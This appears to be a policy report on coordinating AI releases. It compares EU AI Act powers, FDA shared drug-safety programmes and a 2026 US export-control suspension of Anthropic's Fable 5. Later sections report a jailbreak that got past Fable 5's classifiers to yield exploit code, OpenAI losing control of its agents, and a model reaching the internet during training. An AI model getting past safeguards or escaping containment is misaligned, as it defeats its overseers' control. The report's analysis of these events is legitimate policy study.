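The Commission has sent similar questions to many companies in the same week, but ordering them all to wait would be much harder because it would need separate grounds for each model. Suppose three developers are about to release models, and the AI Office suspects that the same technique defeats the safeguards of all three. It could ask each developer for information on the same day and then evaluate each model. If the evaluations raised serious concern, it could request the same fix from all three or ask them to postpone their releases in Europe. But if the third developer had already blocked the technique, the Commission would have no good reason to hold that model back, even if its release put pressure on the other two.

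An emergency order would have the same limit, because it requires signs that the particular developer has broken the Act. The Commission could therefore treat two equally dangerous models differently if one company had assessed the risk properly and the other had not. This is fair to the careful company, but the same requirement prevents the Commission from imposing a general delay simply because the whole industry is moving too fast.

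Binding commitments come closest to coordinated deployment. In separate dialogues, each of the three developers could promise to release its model only after it passes the same test, and the Commission could make all three promises binding. Each could then wait with some confidence that the others would too. The arrangement would require all three to offer the commitment, and it would cover only the European market. A developer that thought the risk was small could decline, release its model and leave the Commission to build a case against it.

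## Shared safety programmes for medicines: when rivals must act together

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can decline to join a common commitment. A law the US Congress passed in 2007 gave drug makers less choice. If a dangerous medicine needed special safety controls, the seller of the brand-name version and any company that wanted to sell a cheaper generic copy had to run those controls together. The companies first had to agree on how to do this, and for some drugs they never reached an agreement.

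### What the programmes control

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) for a drug with serious risks. Some of these programmes consist of a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. Stricter ones contain "elements to assure safe use", such as special certification for prescribers and pharmacies. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *A Look Back at Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) reports 59 programmes in November 2020, 51 of them with such elements.

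Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, treats severe irritable bowel syndrome in women. Its maker withdrew it in 2000 after reports of damage to the colon, and the FDA let it return in 2002 with restrictions. *Decision to waive the requirement for a single, shared system REMS program*, by an FDA official (Conner, 2015), sets out the rules that later applied. Doctors had to attest that they understood the risks, have each patient sign a form, and put a special sticker on a written prescription. Pharmacists could dispense the drug only if they saw the sticker, and only 30 days' supply at a time.

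If five companies sold alosetron and each had its own stickers and forms, doctors and pharmacists would have to learn five systems. The 2007 law, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2010), therefore required the generic and the original to use "a single, shared system" for the stricter elements. The FDA could waive this requirement if the burden of creating a shared system outweighed the benefit, or if a patent or trade secret protected part of the original programme and the generic company had tried and failed to get a licence. The law also barred brand-name companies from using the safety elements to block or delay a generic.

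### Why the brand-name company could afford to wait

The FDA held back a generic's approval until the companies agreed on a shared programme or the agency granted a waiver. Suppose a drug earns its maker $10 million a month in profit without a competitor and $3 million once a generic arrives. Each month of unfinished talks is then worth $7 million to the maker. If a shared programme would save it $200,000 a month in running costs, it would need 35 months of savings to make up for the profit lost by agreeing one month earlier. The generic company might earn only $2 million a month, because competition lowers the price, so it could not afford to pay its rival enough to settle.

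Some brand-name companies also refused to sell samples of their drugs. A generic company cannot complete an application without samples, because it needs them to show that its copy works in the body like the original. An FDA official described both tactics to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017).

However, talks can be slow without anyone obstructing them. The companies have to decide who pays for the programme and who is liable if it fails, and they may be suing each other over patents at the same time. In 2013 Prometheus, which by then owned Lotronex, complained that the FDA had set no clear process and that talks with a rival could expose it to antitrust claims (Gaffney, 2013, *Prometheus Slams FDA for Lack of REMS Clarity*). *Don't sell out safety* adds that generic companies had little reason to negotiate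 in good faith either, because under the liability rules of the time they were not liable for harm from their versions.

### Buprenorphine, 2012 to 2015

The British company Reckitt Benckiser sold buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, in the United States as Suboxone. Suboxone's US patent protection ended in 2009, according to GaBI Online's *FDA approves generic opiate-dependency drugs* (2013). The drug's REMS was meant to reduce accidental overdose, misuse and abuse.

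Reckitt and a group of generic companies began talks on a shared programme in early 2012. According to an FDA memo published with Conner's, Reckitt insisted on settling liability, cost sharing and other preliminary questions before it would consider joining. Makers of other drugs had worked through equally complex questions. On September 25, 2012, Reckitt also petitioned the FDA to approve no generics until the agency had determined whether Reckitt had discontinued its tablets for safety reasons. The FDA called the request premature because Reckitt was still selling the tablets (FDA, 2013).

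On February 22, 2013, the FDA answered the petition, waived the requirement for a shared programme and approved two generic versions. The generic companies then ran a joint programme without Reckitt. They sent letters to certified prescribers and supplied a checklist for documenting safe use, which doctors could replace with their own records. These companies were also competitors, but each wanted to start selling soon, and they managed to agree.

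In its memo on the waiver, the FDA admitted that it had "no effective enforcement mechanism" to make Reckitt take part. It could seize a drug, withdraw its approval or fine its maker, but Congress had designed those powers to protect patients from unsafe medicines. If the FDA had taken Suboxone off the market to punish Reckitt for slow talks, people in treatment for addiction would have lost their medicine. The ban on using safety elements to block generics therefore had little effect.

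The waiver was to last two years. The FDA hoped that Reckitt would agree to a shared programme once generics were on sale and it could no longer gain by stalling. But the two sides did not discuss a shared programme again until the FDA brought them together by telephone on December 4, 2014. On the call, Reckitt said its lawyers had advised it to stay out of further talks because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, was investigating its conduct in the earlier ones. According to the FDA, Reckitt had already stopped distributing the tablets in March 2013.

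The FTC's *Petition of the Federal Trade Commission* (2014) asked a court to make Reckitt hand over documents that it had withheld as confidential advice from its lawyers. The FTC was investigating whether Reckitt had obstructed the negotiations, filed a sham petition with the FDA, and moved patients from tablets to a film that had no generic competition. The FTC's petition describes only suspicions, but whether or not they were correct, the investigation gave Reckitt a reason, or at least an excuse, to stop negotiating.

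In February 2015 the FDA extended the waiver indefinitely. It had found no sign that having two programmes burdened the health system enough to justify ending the waiver, and patients were using more of the cheaper generics. But buprenorphine was an easy case, because neither programme required doctors or pharmacists to enrol or obtain certification, so they could follow both with little difficulty.

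Alosetron was harder because of the stickers. Roxane, a generic company, had applied for approval in October 2009 and asked for a waiver in March 2013. The FDA decided to grant the waiver in April 2015, more than three years after Roxane and Prometheus had first tried to agree. Roxane copied Prometheus's programme almost exactly, and the FDA planned to let pharmacists dispense the generic on either company's sticker. The waiver would last three years, and Roxane had to open its programme to later competitors so that there would never be more than two programmes. The talks may not account for the whole delay, since the last of Prometheus's two listed patents stood until a court struck it down in May 2014.

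### How often talks failed, and what the delay cost

A comparison between drugs supports the view that money caused much of the delay. According to Vote Smart's *Letter to the Hon. Scott Gottlieb* (the FDA's commissioner), only one brand-name company was known to have agreed to a shared programme before its generic competitor won approval. The FDA had approved five other shared programmes, but for those, both the brand-name drug and the generic were already on the market when the requirement was imposed. Delay could no longer keep the generic out, and both companies could lose their approvals if they ignored the requirement. Six cases are not many, and the drugs may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits what happened with buprenorphine.

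The commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, similarly said he believed that brand-name companies sometimes used the negotiations "strategically" to slow down competitors, according to the Center for Biosimilars' *Gottlieb Announces Draft REMS Guidance, Calls for End to Shenanigans*.

The broader figures are weaker. The policy institute American Action Forum reported that only about 8 percent of programmes were shared and blamed failed negotiations. But a manufacturer whose drug has no generic competitor has nobody to share a programme with, so the percentage is a poor measure of how often talks fail. The institute also cited an estimate that late generics cost up to $5.4 billion a year in lost savings. According to the Congressional Research Service, that estimate comes from a study sponsored by the generic drug industry, and it is better treated as an upper bound than as a measurement.

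In 2018 the FDA issued draft guidance to speed up the talks. The agency expected the talks to take no more than five months and said it might grant a waiver without waiting for a request, according to Pink Sheet's *Shared REMS*. In the example above, a firm five-month limit would have reduced the brand-name company's gain from stalling to at most $35 million, so the company would still have had good reason to stall until the limit. The FDA would not arbitrate disputes or advise on business terms, as Center for Biosimilars' *FDA Issues 2 Draft Guidance Documents on REMS Programs* noted. A company that disliked its rival's offer therefore could not ask the FDA for a better one, whereas pesticide companies can take disputes over the price of data to an arbitrator.

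### The CREATES Act of 2019

Congress changed the rule in December 2019 with the CREATES Act (Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples). Under the U.S. Code, a generic company may now use either a shared programme or a separate one that works differently but achieves the same level of safety.

| | Rule of 2007 | Rule since December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The companies cannot agree | The generic waits unless the FDA grants a waiver | The generic can use its own comparable programme |
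| When the FDA can insist on sharing | In every case, unless it grants a waiver | Only if no comparable separate programme would meet the safety requirements |
| The brand-name company refuses to sell samples | No special right to sue | The generic company can sue for samples, legal costs and sometimes a penalty |

A brand-name company can no longer keep a competitor out just by refusing to agree, so it has much less to gain from slow talks. It may still prefer to share if that saves money. The new rule could also lead to more programmes. When the congressional watchdog GAO examined the FDA's earlier waivers, one drug company complained that they burdened health care providers by making them use several systems. Congress addressed this by letting the FDA require a separate programme to be open to other versions of the same drug.

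The right to sue covers samples. GAO found that the FTC had never brought an antitrust case against a company for refusing to sell samples to a generic competitor, so refusing had carried little risk. Under the new procedure, also in the U.S. Code, a generic company sends a written request to a named officer of the brand-name company. If the drug has a strict safety programme, the generic company must also get the FDA's authorisation, for which the agency has 120 days. The brand-name company then has 31 days to deliver the samples, at no more than the wholesale price.

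A generic company that applied to the FDA on January 1 might thus have to wait until early June to sue. If it wins, the court must order the sale and make the brand-name company pay its legal costs. The court can order delivery before deciding about money, so a dispute over damages need not delay the tests. If the brand-name company had no legitimate reason for the delay, or disobeyed the court, it must also pay a penalty large enough to deter refusals. The penalty can be as high as the company's revenue from the drug during the delay, which is more than the profit it made by refusing.

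The Act protects brand-name companies as well. A company can defend itself by showing that it had no stock and no longer made the drug, or that the generic company could have bought enough from a wholesaler. It also isn't liable if the generic company handles the samples unsafely. Supplying samples doesn't violate the drug's safety programme, which removes one argument for refusing.

It is less clear how much the Act has sped up generic competition. In its first year, FDLI reported that no one had yet brought a claim under it. The FDA has since issued 60 authorisations for samples and denied two requests, according to Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*. Generic companies are therefore using the procedure, but these figures don't show how many received samples or brought a drug to market sooner. The small number of lawsuits could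 mean that the threat of being sued persuades brand companies to supply samples, or that small companies would rather not sue.

### Isotretinoin: a shared programme that failed in operation

Isotretinoin, an acne medicine, can cause serious birth defects. Its makers share a programme called iPLEDGE, which requires patients who could become pregnant to take monthly tests and use two forms of contraception. A guest on the podcast A Health Podyssey cited research that found 70 to 80 percent fewer pregnancies among isotretinoin patients than among patients on comparable drugs. The comparison cannot separate the effect of iPLEDGE from other differences between the patients, but it is good evidence that a joint programme can work.

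In December 2021, iPLEDGE moved to a new computer system. Many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not get into their accounts, and because pharmacists need the system's approval to dispense isotretinoin, some patients could not get their medicine. The companies had long since agreed to cooperate, so a better negotiating procedure would not have prevented this. The disruption affected patients of every manufacturer because all the manufacturers used the same system. Separate programmes would have limited the damage, but they would also have duplicated work that a shared programme avoids.

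### Delay in medicines and speed in AI

When rivals are ordered to agree on a shared programme, talks are likely to stall if one party profits from delay and no default takes effect when they fail. The FDA ended the stalemate over buprenorphine by letting the generics go on sale with their own programme. The law had allowed the FDA to waive the shared-programme requirement since 2007, but only at its discretion, so a brand-name company could hope its rival would not get a waiver.

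AI developers usually gain from releasing a model quickly, so the same default would have the opposite effect. If companies could release their models without agreeing on a joint safety test, a developer in a hurry could avoid the test by refusing every proposal. Barring all of them from releasing new models until they agreed would give that developer a reason to settle, but it would also let any company that gains from the delay block the others. A developer whose current model leads the market would be in Reckitt's position, and one that had fallen behind could prolong the talks while it caught up.

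An authority could avoid both problems by setting its own test in advance, to apply on a fixed date unless the developers had agreed on one that was at least as strict. The timing would then not depend on anyone's consent. This would be harder for AI than for alosetron, where Roxane could copy a programme that had been running for years and the FDA could compare the two element by element. An AI regulator would have to write the default test itself and judge whether the developers' alternative was as strict.

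## How the US government stopped and steered model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government stopped an AI release without having set a test in advance. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models three days after their launch, and Anthropic shut both down for all customers. Commerce lifted the ban 18 days later. Since then the Trump administration has steered releases mainly through requests and voluntary agreements, although officials have reminded companies that export controls remain available.

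### The launch of Fable 5 and the order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that, according to Anthropic, finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

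Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say he was worried, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026). About 24 hours of talks followed, involving Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*.

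At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Lutnick. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters to tell an individual company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied that evening, but complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern. The National Law Review described the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

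### Why a rule about nationality shut the models down everywhere

Export law mostly covers what leaves the country, but it also covers some transfers inside it. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. The rule exists because someone who learns how a sensitive technology works can take that knowledge home. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals.

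If a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Seattle asks Fable 5 to check some code, Anthropic has made an export to Canada under the Commerce Department's reading of the law. An American colleague could legally make the same request. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the directive did not prevent the American from forwarding the answer.

Anthropic could not tell these two engineers apart. People sign up for an AI service with an email address, and the company doesn't ask their nationality. Anthropic could have blocked internet addresses outside the United States, but people abroad can disguise their location, and the Canadian in Seattle has a US one. Many people also use Fable 5 through other companies' software, which sends it requests automatically.

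Even an accurate method of guessing which users were foreign nationals would have left many violations. If 100 million foreign nationals used the model and Anthropic correctly identified 99 percent of them, a million would have kept their access. Export law carries criminal penalties, so Anthropic, with a few hours to decide, had a strong reason to switch the models off for everyone. Its less capable models stayed online.

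### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which became public when Bloomberg published his letter on June 16. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

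Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt probably receives no controlled technology, because the user gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release. Export rules also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

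Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had placed remote access to software outside export law. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the bureau doesn't have it yet.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers can give away its abilities even if its weights stay secret. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek in China, do this. That is a good reason to restrict customers who send suspiciously large numbers of questions, but a poor reason to ban people in Toronto who ask only a few.

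The regulation on military intelligence is also a bad fit, because it concerns particular countries, and a licence requirement for every foreign person had no precedent. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

The government's legal case was strongest when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Yet these employees were among the first the government exempted.

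Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The order's weak legal basis did little to limit Commerce's power in practice, because Anthropic preferred to comply and negotiate.

### What Anthropic gave in return

Access came back in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that a named list of organisations could use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because its users were few and known, whereas nobody could list everyone who might use Fable 5.

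On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

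Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It promised government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to set aside computing power for joint research. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require none of this, so the government got more access from a suspension of less than three weeks than those laws provide.

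Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy the technique is to find. If companies and officials had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about a score then.

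### The government's account and Anthropic's

The two sides agree on most of the dates but not on what happened between those dates. The table is based on statements by officials and company sources in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), S&P Global (2026) and the sources above.

| | Government officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
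|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and failed to honour a recent presidential order on AI and cybersecurity | The government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5 |
| Before the order | Officials spent hours asking chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused | A caller gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat |
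| The jailbreak | A risk to national security | A narrow technique that gave no access to the model's special hacking abilities |
| Basis for the decision | The government's own evaluation of the risks | Verbal evidence of one possible jailbreak |

Both accounts of the talks could be true, since officials may have spent the morning trying to persuade Amodei and then set a deadline. The call came at 1 p.m., so the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30, before Anthropic had received a written order. The letter arrived almost three hours later.

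Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the jailbreak was. It tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that each could produce the same demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. But Anthropic tested only what was in Amazon's report, and the government may have feared that the same technique would work for something worse.

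The government has not published an evaluation that would show this. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards, which had supposedly made the order necessary, and the improved ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

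Officials have also not explained why they reportedly suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak. Semafor, the news site that reported the suspicion, could not establish its basis, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. About two weeks earlier, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls because an entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the access without needing the threat.

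It is also unclear why the government considered Fable 5 safe to release on June 30. The new classifier removed very little danger if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same things. If the danger was as serious as the government says, blocking one technique was not enough, since Anthropic itself expects people to find others. The commitments explain the timing more easily than the technical fix does. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), but he did not publish any criteria for approval.

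### Voluntary reviews with export controls in reserve

On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it, and may work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, called the order "voluntary in form" but noted that it sets up a substantial process for reviewing models, including classified tests that the National Security Agency runs.

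On June 26, OpenAI similarly limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report that the administration had asked for this. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and, according to Axios, said that such government reviews were not sustainable.

The administration has also asked that American agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The request places little burden on a developer if both governments can finish testing in time, but if the American tests run late, Britain may also learn of a danger late.

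The White House completed its framework for the 30-day reviews in early August but did not publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies would know the details. The hacking tests and the threshold that determines which models they cover are classified, according to The Next Web. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term.

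During a review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. The framework therefore covers internal deployment, at least for those 30 days, while most of the laws in earlier sections cover it only through reports. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This gap is odd because, if the government finds a problem, a developer can withdraw a closed model but not weights that thousands of people have already copied.

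Companies may decline to take part in the voluntary review. But when asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Another official had told Axios in June that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Developers therefore have good reason to see the review as a condition for avoiding export controls.

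The threat of suspension works mainly because nobody knows how long one would last. If a model earns $10 million a day, a 30-day review could delay $300 million in sales, while an 18-day suspension like Anthropic's would cost $180 million. On these figures alone, a company would skip the review even if it were certain to be suspended. But it can't be sure a suspension would end after 18 days, and a sudden shutdown also breaks promises to customers. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and Fortune (2026) noted that the risk of another shutdown could hinder the offering.

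### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what news reports called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies agreed to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions of safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

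The accord might still have some indirect legal effect. A company that falsely told customers or investors it was following the accord could face deception claims, and California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But a company could openly leave the accord without breaking any such rule. Competition law may also restrict the planned discussions, because they would bring competitors together.

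On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's role should be. Under its charter, partly reported in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, the Force will treat industry as the main manager of AI risks, review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommend stronger federal responses "under existing authorities". If it keeps to that charter, it is more likely to propose new uses for powers such as export controls than to ask Congress for a law written for AI.

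The table separates legal duties from requests, and shows what a company would risk by refusing.

| Step in 2026 | Does it bind the company? | What refusal could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Call asking Anthropic to withdraw its models, June 12 | No | Export controls, which followed that day |
| "Is informed" letter, June 12 | Yes, unless a court sets it aside | Criminal penalties |
| OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, June | No | Nothing officials have specified publicly |
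| Anthropic's commitments, June 30 | No statute requires them | A new licence requirement |
| Request to test before Britain, and 30-day reviews | No | "Tools at our disposal" for skipping the review |
| White House accord, September 29 | No | Mainly damage to the company's reputation |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | It imposes no duties on companies | Depends on what it recommends |

Only the June 12 letter was a suspension order in the full sense, but it makes several of the requests harder to refuse. A developer that receives such a request now knows that Commerce can stop a model within a day, even on a disputed reading of the law.

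### The case for acting first

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials believe a model is giving foreign hackers a dangerous ability, they shouldn't leave it online during weeks of hearings. It calls a fast, broad suspension the conservative choice. Officials first stop the release of the technology and then judge the technical merits, because they can restore a model they suspended by mistake but can't undo an attack on a hospital or a power grid.

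Suppose a suspension would cost the developer and its customers $200 million, and leaving the model online carries a 1 in 100 chance of $50 billion in damage. The expected damage from leaving it online is $500 million, so an official would be right to suspend it, even though 99 times out of 100 the suspension will look like an overreaction afterwards.

This calculation assumes that the suspension would prevent the damage. If attackers can do the same thing with models that remain on sale, suspending one model costs $200 million and prevents almost nothing. Anthropic's tests of weaker models are therefore central to the dispute. On June 12, officials did not have finished results from those tests, and Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, so caution was defensible that first evening. Keeping Fable 5 offline for another two weeks was much harder to defend if the tests held up.

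There is also a case for some secrecy and discretion. A public description of an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers use it, and developers could train their models to do well on a published test. Discretion lets officials respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. But none of this requires the government to hide who makes the decision, how a company can answer the evidence or what the company must do to make a model available again. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives developers a hearing even after an urgent order. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a transparent and fair process, and two bills in Congress would write emergency orders into law.

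### Unwritten thresholds and political use

The order came during a long quarrel between Anthropic and the administration. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in the dispute over military use of its models. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

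Officials deny that the two disputes were connected, and they had a reason to single out Anthropic, since they considered Mythos more capable than any other model on the market. There is no proof that they acted out of spite, but some of their remarks were more about the company's behavior than about its model. One official complained to Axios that "they screwed us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that, if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might solve the problem, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". The administration also disliked Anthropic's choice of an outside security expert, whom it regarded as a "radical Democrat". A published threshold would have let outsiders check whether any of this mattered by comparing the model with the standard.

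Unwritten thresholds are a problem even when officials act in good faith. A developer that doesn't know what will trigger an order may hold back a useful model or release a dangerous one. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to end the controls. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency process that Congress requires for designating an emerging technology. Kessler later said he had needed no interagency review, because "is informed" letters don't go through the same process as licences.

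Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with officials about their models. Amazon's role makes this worse, because Amazon is a partner of Anthropic that also develops its own models, and its warning led to a competing product's removal from the market. No evidence shows that Amazon acted for commercial reasons, and Politico's source said that the government had asked it for feedback. But if a report to the government can have this result, developers will be more careful about letting other companies test their models.

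Customers may also hedge against the next shutdown. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of August 3, five Democratic senators argued that unpredictable orders push buyers towards cheap Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so the rise doesn't show that customers switched. European politicians drew a similar conclusion to the senators, and several called for AI that no foreign government could switch off.

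The senators also asked what authority officials have to tell a developer to change a model while mentioning a possible export control, and how they record such demands. This informal pressure is harder to control than a formal order. Legion LegalTech could sue over the June 12 letter because it was a signed, dated order that gave two legal grounds. If Anthropic had taken its models down within 90 minutes of the telephone call, Commerce would not have needed to write the letter, and Anthropic's customers would have had no order to challenge.

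## Joint slowdowns by AI companies and competition law

On September 12, 2026, three months after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that models were improving faster than companies could make them safe. A company can slow down on its own, but agreeing with competitors to do so may break American antitrust law, which treats most agreements between competitors to produce less as illegal.

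### Amodei's three steps

The law firm Holland & Knight explains that Amodei acted when he did because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which shortened the time between generations, and because OpenAI had lost control of its agents in July.

His first step is to let independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check safety procedures and report incidents as they happen, much as government supervisors do inside large banks. A company can do this without a competitor's consent, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. It later hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Accenture has more reason to please Anthropic than a government supervisor has to please a bank.

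Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. For example, if a model could break into computers on its own at a certain success rate, it would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer trained it further or released it. Companies could also limit the computing power they use in training or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and might require the government to mediate or waive antitrust rules. Finally, non-democratic governments would join, with international inspections to verify that everyone complied.

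The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, as Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse it, arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel.

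### Separate pauses and joint talks

Since then, the companies have talked to one another but slowed down separately. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, the talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety, not a slowdown, and Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver. The White House accord later that month added promises about controls and audits, but news reports of it don't mention a common pace.

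On September 20, a fault in the network filters let an OpenAI model get onto the internet during training. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). OpenAI has since acknowledged that the pause hurt its competitive position. This fits the earlier two-developer example, where a developer that waits alone does worst.

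Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready by January.

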